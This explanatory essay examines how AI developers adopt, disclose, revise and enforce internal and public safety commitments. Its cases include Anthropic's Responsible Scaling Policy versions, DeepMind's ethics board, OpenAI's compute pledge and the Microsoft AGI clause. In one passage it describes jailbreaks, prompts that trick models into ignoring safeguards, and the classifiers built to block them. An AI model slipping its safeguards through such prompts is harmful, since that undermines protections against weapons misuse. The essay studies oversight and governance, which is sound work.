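# Internal-only policy commitments at AI developers: their status, disclosure and enforceability

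## What an internal-only commitment is

An internal-only commitment is a rule or promise that an organisation has adopted about its own future conduct but has not published. At AI developers, managers may set conditions that a new model has to meet before launch, or standards for what it may write. They may also promise a research team a share of the company's computing power, bar customers from certain uses, or assure staff that the company will never take on a particular kind of work. People outside the company may see a summary of the commitment, learn of it years later from a court file, or never hear of it.

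The best-known developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Their most visible rules are in safety frameworks, documents that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four joined them later. The research organisation METR introduced the idea of these frameworks. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

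Most frameworks build on a conditional commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying release or further development if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, described it this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to make sure ordinary users had no easy way to get that help.

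These frameworks are public, but they can depend on decisions that stay inside the company. As Karnofsky read it in 2024, Google DeepMind's framework named dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards without specifying which safeguard went with which level. The company would decide that case by case, so readers had to trust it to choose suitable safeguards.

### Commitments, forecasts and working practices

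A company makes a commitment when it rules out some of its own later choices, so that making one of those choices would break the commitment. A forecast such as "we expect our next model to need stronger safeguards" is not a commitment, because the company breaks nothing if the forecast turns out to be wrong. An aspiration is not a commitment either, since a company that falls short of one needs to give at most an explanation. A working practice is what a team currently does, and the team can stop doing it at any time without going back on its word.

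All four appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which is a commitment. It expects to keep meeting its recommended standard against the misuse of models for weapons but says it cannot guarantee this, which makes the statement a forecast. It calls its targets for better safeguards "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The safeguards described in its risk reports are harder to classify, and a quick reader could easily mistake the descriptions for promises. Anthropic undertakes either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, so the safeguard itself is more or less a practice it can revoke, and the commitment is to the reporting.

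Contract lawyers make a similar distinction. Open Casebook's *Illusory Promises* contrasts an offer to sell a car "if I feel like it", which binds nobody, with an offer to sell it if it rains tomorrow, which is valid because the seller does not control the weather. A company rule that managers will delay a launch "if we judge the risk too high" resembles the first offer. A rule that delays the launch until the model passes a fixed test is closer to the second, at least as long as the people who want the launch cannot change the test.

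*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update its policy at any time, and pointed to a defined process that ends with board approval. That process slows change and requires several identifiable people to agree to it, but the company can still drop the rule.

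In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written when Anthropic replaced its framework with a less rigid third version, Karnofsky concedes that the company could always revise the policy and that it bears responsibility for the impression that it could not. He does not consider revisability a defect, because rigid rules can hold a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety. He also argues that a rule need not be ironclad to have an effect, because people will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard that their company has announced. The embarrassment argument is weaker for an unannounced rule, since only colleagues would know that the standard had been missed. It seems reasonable to call a revisable rule a commitment as long as the person who wants to break it cannot repeal it alone.

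### Four questions

Four questions fix the status of any commitment. Who can read it? Who can change it? Who checks it? What follows a breach?

Anthropic's policy is a convenient test case because anyone can read it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake who elect some of the directors. Anthropic also promises to post any new version by the day it takes effect. The same officer is the first check on compliance, and interprets the policy, approves launches under it and receives reports of breaches. Staff can instead go to an executive who does not answer to the officer. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. When someone reports a breach,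 the company promises to investigate, correct what it confirms and update the board every quarter. It "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. These governance rules set no fixed penalty.

A developer that misses a commitment may change the rule. In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) listed four shortfalls against the first version of the policy. One was a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month deadline. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well have been sensible, but outsiders could assess it only because Anthropic had published both the old deadline and the lapse. If the deadline had been an internal rule, they would have seen no sign of the change.

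Checking matters because an organisation can keep a rule on paper without following it in daily work. Sociologists call a lasting gap between rule and practice decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to gain legitimacy, then minimise inspection because it would put the inconsistencies on record. Most of their examples were hospitals and schools, but they also included research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise.

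### Disclosure levels

The disclosure level of a commitment is the answer to the first question, who may read it. Suppose a developer has the rule that nobody may use a new model internally before it passes test X. (Developers often put a model to work on their own code and research before any customer sees it.)

At the lowest level, the rule is an oral assurance from the chief executive to the head of safety. If a team starts using an untested model a month later, the head of safety can do little except object or resign, because the two leaders may honestly remember the assurance differently, such as whether "use" included a small trial. The rule probably lapses when either of them leaves the company.

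Writing the rule down for a few leaders settles its wording and lets a successor find it. A director who has a copy can raise a breach with the board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But the engineers do not know the rule exists, so they can break it unintentionally and will not recognise a breach by anyone else.

Telling all staff probably makes more difference than any later step, because the engineers who start up the model are best placed to see that test X never ran. They can refuse to go on, ask about it in a meeting or report it through an internal channel. Some may go outside the company, either by whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel that law or policy may protect, or by leaking the text. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning for its risk reports. It promises to give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees,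 and notes that they will be able to raise concerns if the public version omits too much.

An outside evaluator examines models or records under an agreement with the developer, and their career does not depend on the company. The evaluator can compare the rule with the test records, report a discrepancy to the board and refuse to vouch for the company. The agreement determines how much the evaluator may publish. Anthropic's policy allows external reviewers of its risk reports to publish their concerns as long as they do not disclose confidential information. Unlike an engineer at the company, however, an evaluator sees mainly what the company provides.

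If a statute gives it the power, a regulator can demand the records, question managers, and impose a penalty if the law attaches one to the breach. Without such a statute, a regulator that has read the rule still cannot enforce it.

Publishing a commitment in full lets customers, journalists, investors, competitors and legislators see it. They can cite it when they criticize the company, take their business elsewhere or press for a law, and a few may find grounds to sue. But hardly any of them can check whether the company ran a test it promised, so they mostly depend on staff, an evaluator or a regulator to notice a breach.

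Different readers can hold different versions of the same document, because a company may redact (remove) passages before sharing it. Anthropic promises its regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted risk report, but an external reviewer may receive a fuller one, so an outsider can read more than most employees. The public gets the most heavily redacted version, with a notice of each redaction.

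A text can also change level. Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Between those dates, the revision was an internal-only commitment. Outsiders know about that interval because Anthropic disclosed when it had released the policy internally.

### Forms of adoption and repeal

Companies adopt rules in several forms, and the form largely determines who can undo them. The table shows who can usually undo each form, though company law, a corporate charter or the wording of the rule can add conditions.

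| Form | Who adopts it | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The directors, by vote | The directors, by a later vote |
| Executive policy | The chief executive or another senior manager | The same manager, a successor, or the board |
| Team standard | A team or its head | The team, its head, or anyone above them |
| Contract term | The company and another party | Both parties together, unless the contract lets one withdraw |
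| Promise to staff | A manager who speaks for the company | Management, for the future; staff who relied on it may have a claim |

The rule about test X could take any of these forms. If it is a team standard, the head of research can quickly drop it to meet a deadline. If it is a board resolution, repealing it takes a vote, which would probably be minuted. If it is a term in a contract with a large customer, the company can't change it alone, even if the contract is confidential. An unpublished rule can therefore be harder to repeal than a published one.

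A board can also limit its own discretion a little by giving another body a role in the decision. Anthropic's directors have to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before they change the safety framework, but they do not need its consent. They still have a reason to listen to the trust, because it can elect directors and over time appoint a majority of them, according to Anthropic's (2026) overview of its voluntary commitments.

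Companies can generally adopt rules in any of these forms without publishing them. Some statutes make exceptions, such as California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Otherwise publication is voluntary, and companies seldom publish routine rules, such as who may open which files, who signs off on a product change, or how much a team may spend. Most company rules are of this kind. Nobody seems to have counted them at AI developers, so that claim rests on general knowledge of how firms work and a few glimpses of internal rules.

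AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing in AI, pointed out that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, and that the company handled other misconduct under policies it had not yet made public. In October 2024, Anthropic also described its planned security controls only in general terms, withholding details that might have weakened its defences if published.

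## Why a company publishes a commitment or keeps it internal

### Reasons for silence

Security is the easiest reason to accept for keeping a commitment internal, but it justifies less secrecy than companies might like. A thief who knows exactly which alarms guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) can plan around those alarms. The company can usually publish the rule without disclosing the details of the alarms. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that access to its weights would need more than one person's authorisation and that it would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The announcement hardly helps a thief who does not know which files are fake.

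Publishing a rule can reveal a security weakness. In May 2025 Anthropic published an amendment that excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. A foreign intelligence service could see that as a reason to recruit an employee. But customers and legislators also had good reason to want to know about the exclusion, so the company had to choose between informing them and keeping the information from attackers.

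Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows redaction of proprietary information, including technical details of models and training methods. Rules of conduct seldom contain much of this. A promise to test a model before launch gives a rival nothing to copy, although a promise of computing power might reveal the company's priorities, and a launch condition might hint at what an unreleased model can do. A company can also show sensitive text to outsiders who are not rivals. Anthropic commits to redacting the reviewer's copy of a risk report under formal external review only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and accepts that sensitivity alone is not a sufficient reason. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a text from all outsiders, even if it may justify withholding it from the public.

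A company's lawyers may worry that customers or investors will quote a public promise in a lawsuit. Keeping the commitment internal only partly protects the company, since a court can sometimes order it to hand over internal documents. A company can also limit its legal risk by drafting carefully. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than in any statutory sense, and the company deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

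A stronger reason to keep a commitment internal is that managers can change it without explaining themselves to anyone outside. Publication does not seem to hinder small changes, though. Anthropic revised its public policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and four of those revisions came after the rewrite of February 2026. The rewrite itself took much longer, coming a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. That year was largely wasted if the old rule was bad, but publication is supposed to cause such a delay when a rule is good and commercially inconvenient.

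### Silence as protection against charges of hypocrisy

A company that advertises a high standard invites people to look for where it falls short, so it may keep quiet about the standard. In *Strategic Silence* (2018), W. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis compared members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index that publicised their membership with members that did not. The index admits companies that score well on environmental and social measures against others in their industry. Carlos and Lewis found that companies tended to withhold news of their membership when announcing it would expose them to charges of hypocrisy. The study was observational, so the motive is inferred from which companies stayed silent.

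Some companies also hide their climate targets, a practice called "greenhushing". South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed about 1,200 companies for a 2022 report. Nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based targets, which are targets in line with the emissions cuts climate scientists consider necessary. A survey of intentions cannot show how much of this was due to fear of criticism rather than other reasons, such as legal advice.

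AI developers probably feel the same fear, perhaps more strongly, because a company in the index has already earned its place, whereas a developer that promises to meet a safety standard may still fail. But journalists watch a large AI developer closely whatever it announces, so silence protects it less from scrutiny. The companies in both examples were also hiding something creditable. An AI developer's silence could conceal a demanding rule, a weak one or no rule at all, and the research on sustainability gives outsiders no way to tell which.

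### What publication can achieve

Most of the detailed evidence that a public commitment changes a company's behaviour comes from Karnofsky, who helped run the work he describes. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The company wanted its models to withstand jailbreaks from users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, so researchers built classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

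Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decide who should have an exemption. Partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy only some of them would have treated the work as urgent, so the defence would have been weak. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

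A published report on these safeguards had a similar effect. When someone proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The company could still make the change, but it needed a reason it was willing to publish.

The effect on security was more mixed. A public target can motivate staff without directing them to the most useful work. Staff worked hard on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, but Karnofsky worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it meant protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access, and others thought it was less demanding.

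Publication also gives other companies and legislators something to copy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, names laws in California, New York and the European Union that built on the safety frameworks of Anthropic and the companies that followed it. Karnofsky argues that this happens because legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. Laws now require companies to have a framework, but he concedes that he has seen none come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

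Trust is harder to measure, but there is some testimony about recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of the company's hires joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He says he asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on applicants having heard of the practice before they choose an employer.

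### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, prompted the fullest recorded argument about how much a developer should promise in public. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The third version removed this language, which readers had taken to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

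The promise had always had an exception, set out in a footnote. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the United States government to act.

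Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals did not keep up, but under the third version it begins from more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It keeps a narrower commitment to delay, which applies if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then hold back development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

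The security commitments changed in the same way. Anthropic kept its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, but no longer promises to reach RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. It now lists that standard among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it will advocate but cannot commit to following alone.

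Two new kinds of document were meant to make up for these losses. The regular risk reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's own staff use, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for better safeguards, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set this goal in February with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027, and completed it on 6 October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result, so meeting the goal is weak evidence that it was demanding enough.

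### Which documents the public can read

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported that Anthropic had discussed possible updates "to keep humans in control of frontier model development" in its stock-market prospectus, so it may have revised version 3.4 since then or may do so soon. The table shows who may read what under version 3.4.

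| Document | Readers inside Anthropic | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Everyone | Full text, with a log of changes |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Redacted |
| Risk report | At least 200 employees without redactions; other regular-clearance staff with minimal ones | Redacted, with a notice of each redaction |
| Staff comments on a risk report | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust | No promise to publish |
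| Yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Not stated | No promise to publish |

Outsiders can read the full rules but only part of the evidence that Anthropic followed them. Serious disagreement about a model would probably appear first in the staff comments, which the company has not committed to publishing.

Anthropic has also changed the disclosure levels since February. At first, as Williams and Freund note, all regular-clearance staff were to receive the unredacted risk reports. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it limited the unredacted reports to the smaller group in the table because it considered some information too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company, so most employees may now see a little less. The same revision made the public notices of redaction compulsory.

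### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and defends nearly all of it. He says the original commitments had three purposes: to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that legislators might later require, and to help people agree on how dangerous the models were. He also says that getting one company to pause voluntarily was never a core aim.

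Karnofsky's main complaint about Anthropic's old policy is that it set targets nobody knew how to reach. The next level of safeguards would have meant protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could work on projects that would probably fail, or improve security bit by bit and hope the models didn't reach the threshold. Neither option had the urgency of the earlier work on jailbreaks, which was difficult but possible.

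He also argues that the policy distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its rules would require it to slow down or stop. Assessors knew this, and Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the model fell short. He does not believe that they made unreasonable calls, but the calls were getting harder. Two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

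A further difficulty is that a company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show anyone else that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped on its own in this situation would look alarmist and that its rivals would carry on.

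Events in November 2026 offer a partial test of Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement. In an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic stated that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-assisted research, which is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Such a declaration could have forced a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it mainly requires the company to carry out security projects, monitor internal development and report on the results. As Karnofsky's argument would predict, Anthropic made the declaration once it had less burdensome consequences. However, a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, and some investors may like to hear that progress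 is about to speed up.

The declaration also shows how much the wording matters. Version 3.4 requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. The day before the amendment, the company published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have crossed the threshold but that this judgement was uncertain. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company without being required to have a particular model reviewed.

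Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, weakening the promise is only one way to relieve it. The pressure arises because the company that judges the model also bears the consequences of an unfavourable judgement. An independent assessor, such as an embedded evaluator, could judge the model instead, without any change to the promise. Karnofsky would reply that an independent assessor cannot make an impossible safeguard possible. That objection applies to protection against state-backed attackers, but much less to a commitment to finish a set of tests or delay a launch by a month.

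### The dispute over trust

Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. Some had publicly argued for Anthropic's approach, or taken jobs there, because they believed the company would stop if the danger grew too great. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a policy the company could drop whenever it stopped liking it was not a promise. In his view, Anthropic should have presented it as an internal document that it was releasing for transparency and that made no promises about the future.

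Karnofsky replies that he always regarded the first version as a draft, and he thinks people should expect a new kind of risk policy to change beyond recognition as a company learns from using it. He rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, pointing out that this change took a year of effort. He allows that there is probably some truth in the complaint that Anthropic broke a promise, but says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom, or who made an important decision because of a promise.

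That last answer is only partly convincing. People rarely record why they accepted a job, and Amodei says that many recruits came because of practices like these. But joining a company for its reputation for care differs from joining because it promised to pause, and nobody appears to have counted how many people joined because of the promise. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding, and they expect some people to trust its new commitments less. They still prefer an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They worry more that other developers will copy the retreat but leave out the risk reports.

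The damage to trust is hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2026. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) described a company losing allies who had helped build it. By then the company had also sold shares to the public, which alone might have alienated some of them.

### Softer promises or secret ones

Very little in Karnofsky's case supports keeping commitments internal. He objects to promises that are too rigid or impossible to keep, and an internal promise can be both. Suppose Anthropic had moved its old pause rule into a confidential board resolution. If the staff who assessed models had been told about the rule, they would still have known that an unwelcome result could stop the company's work. If they hadn't been told, they would have felt no pressure from it to build better safeguards either.

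Keeping a commitment internal would make changing course less embarrassing, but it would also remove much of what Karnofsky values. He thinks the old policy got most of its force from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. A rule that all staff can read might keep part of that force, since a manager can still mention a missed goal in somebody's performance review. But rivals could not match a rule they had not seen, and legislators could not adapt it. Karnofsky also hopes that outsiders will compare the quality of different companies' risk reports, which requires the companies to publish them.

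He has written a private document about when a pause by a single company would be a good idea, and outsiders know of it only because he mentioned it. It is his own thinking rather than a company rule, and he may publish a version. He has not turned it into a commitment because he thinks the right decision would depend on the politics of the moment and on which evidence people would find persuasive, and he has little confidence that he could write those conditions down in advance. This is an argument against making the commitment at all, whether public or internal.

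A company could also do both, keeping a strict target internal and publishing a looser one, so that narrowly missing the strict target would alert its managers without causing a scandal. This may be sensible management, but outsiders would have no reason to give the company credit for the stricter target, because a company without one would look the same to them.

Williams and Freund suggest instead that a company make firm public promises about things it controls. Anthropic could commit to a minimum staff or budget for the goals in its roadmap, or require board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability. It could keep these promises without inventing a defence against foreign intelligence services, and a rival's behaviour would seldom be a good excuse for breaking them.

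## Promises whose text or working terms outsiders never saw

A minimum budget for safety work, of the kind Williams and Freund suggest, would be harder to check than it sounds, because a company that promised one could decide in private which spending counts, over what period, and who adds it up. These are the promise's working terms, meaning the definitions, thresholds and accounting rules that determine what it requires in practice. A company that announces a promise but keeps its working terms internal gets most of the credit for publishing, while its managers keep much of the freedom that an unpublished rule would give them.

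Outsiders may not see a promise's terms even when the company isn't trying to deceive them. The terms may be in a contract that the other party also wants to keep confidential, or in a passage that a statute allows the company to redact. Sometimes nobody has settled the terms, and the people who made the promise would disagree about what it meant. Outsiders can't easily tell these situations apart.

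### The ethics board in DeepMind's sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind, a young London research company, in January 2014 for about $650 million. As part of the deal, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of DeepMind's technology. The companies did not confirm this when they announced the sale. The public learned of the board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years later. In an early report, *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Hustad wrote that Google was developing the board as part of the deal.

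Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed, but they would not name its members or describe its discussions. In January 2016 The Guardian asked the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would release any information about it. He said the board had convened, was internal and dealt with confidential matters, and had so far mostly been educating its members. A year later DeepMind again declined to give details.

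The company had created a separate, more open board for its health projects, including its work with British hospitals. That board's members were named, unpaid and free to speak in public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the lack of public information about the main board, arguing that a body concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. That reasonably explains a slow start, but not why the company withheld the members' names.

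DeepMind may have given up money for this promise. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board. He added that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

More of the terms became public over the years, but the text never did. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843, citing one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, reported that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to the summary in 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created,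 meaning AI that could match people across a broad range of tasks.

Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* has since added a named witness, a lawyer called Harrison who advised Google on the acquisition. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and co-founder Mustafa Suleyman insisted on a ban on military use. They also wanted a review committee of founders and prominent outsiders, which would dilute Google's control over what it was buying. Harrison told Mallaby that he had doubted whether a company could sign a contract that kept it from pursuing its shareholders' best interests, and had worried that shareholders would sue. Google's founders shared his concerns at first but came to agree with Hassabis. Harrison's account makes it much more likely that a real agreement existed, but he was recalling the negotiations years later and did not supply the final wording.

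The Verge reported that the board's scope and membership were still unclear in 2021, and that another body "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. In 2026 Google began moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, nearer to its lobbyists. Some insiders feared that the team would lose independence, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

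Google may have breached its agreement with DeepMind, but outsiders cannot tell because neither party has published it. If the agreement gave a mixed board a permanent say over DeepMind's technology, handing oversight to Google executives probably broke it. If the board's powers began only when DeepMind built AGI, or if DeepMind's leaders agreed to amend the contract, that change was not a breach. Google has also since taken a Pentagon contract, but outsiders do not know what the agreement's ban on military use covered or whether it was still in force.

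### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. It did not say how much compute that was, whether "secured" included chips on order, or how fast researchers would get their share.

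Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The words "to date" suggest a much smaller amount, because a fast-growing developer soon has far more chips than it did in July 2023. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips in the first year of such a promise and doubles the number every year. It devotes 5,000 chips to safety research in the first year and more in each later year. The figures in the table are invented. The last row is in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year.

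| Year of the promise | Chips held | Chips used for safety | 20% of the first year's chips | 20% of that year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Total chip-years | 1,500,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 300,000 |

If the promise is measured against the compute held at the start and counted as a four-year total, the company must provide 80,000 chip-years and does exactly that. If it must provide 20,000 chips every year, the company breaks the promise in the first two years and keeps it in the last two with the same allocation. If the base grows with the company, it falls short every year and ends up providing little more than a quarter of what it promised.

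On an even looser reading, "over the next four years" could mean that the company spreads a fifth of one year's worth of its original compute over the whole period, which comes to 5,000 chips a year. The allocation in the example meets that from the start. So at the end of the first year, a researcher could complain of having a quarter of the promised chips, a manager could reply that the company is on schedule, and both could be honest.

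The dispute began around May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never came near 20%. If those accounts are right, the team did not get what its members thought OpenAI had promised them. The accounts don't show how much OpenAI spent on safety elsewhere, or whether it had to deliver any particular amount by then.

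US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it planned to honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety, and that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. It said it continued to uphold the commitment but gave no figures.

OpenAI's 2023 wording gave this some support. It called the new team its main research bet but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". Critics who treated the compute as the team's property were therefore claiming more than OpenAI had written, although people inside the company and close to it seem to have understood the promise as the critics did.

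But the letter was looser than the original in two other ways, both of which make the promise easier to keep. It gave the purpose as "AI safety", which is broader than OpenAI's 2023 wording, "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". A filter that stops today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice would count as AI safety but probably not as superintelligence alignment. The letter also gave the period only as "multi-year", while OpenAI had originally promised the compute over four years.

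Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the company broke its compute commitment. On the most lenient reading of the schedule, it has until July 2027 to meet it. Even then, an outsider could not judge whether it had without knowing how much compute the company held in July 2023 and which projects it counted toward the commitment.

### The profit figure in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's public charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also told the public that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not extend to AGI. Readers could reasonably see this as a safeguard, since a board with a charitable mission could withhold the most powerful technology from the company's largest investor, but the contract with Microsoft was confidential.

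In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a very different definition the year before, under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors, so the figure is better supported than a rumour, but neither company published the clause. Wired reported in 2025 that the contract contained both this profit test and the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's board could apply the charter definition by itself, but Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have met the profit test.

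Even an exact threshold of $100 billion in profit leaves room for dispute. If a new system were likely to earn $20 billion a year, it would take five years to reach that sum, but OpenAI might argue that the system was capable of earning it on the day it was finished. Microsoft could answer that five-year forecasts in this industry are unreliable. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had agreed on a forecasting method or on which costs to subtract when calculating profit.

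OpenAI and Microsoft replaced much of this arrangement before any public dispute over whether OpenAI had met the figure. In October 2025 they announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the announcement contained no definition of AGI for the panel to apply. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI. In April 2026 they amended the contract again, so that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

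The panel would have judged a declaration of AGI more independently than either company. But by the time the companies agreed to the panel, a declaration would no longer have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models, and the clause had looked like a safeguard because of that cutoff. Outsiders know about the change because the companies chose to announce it. Without the leak, outsiders would probably not have understood the earlier definition at all.

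### Anthropic and the capability frontier

Several people came away from conversations with Anthropic's leaders believing that the company would not release models more capable than any its rivals had made public. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed competing models on common tests. Some of those people thought the company had broken its word.

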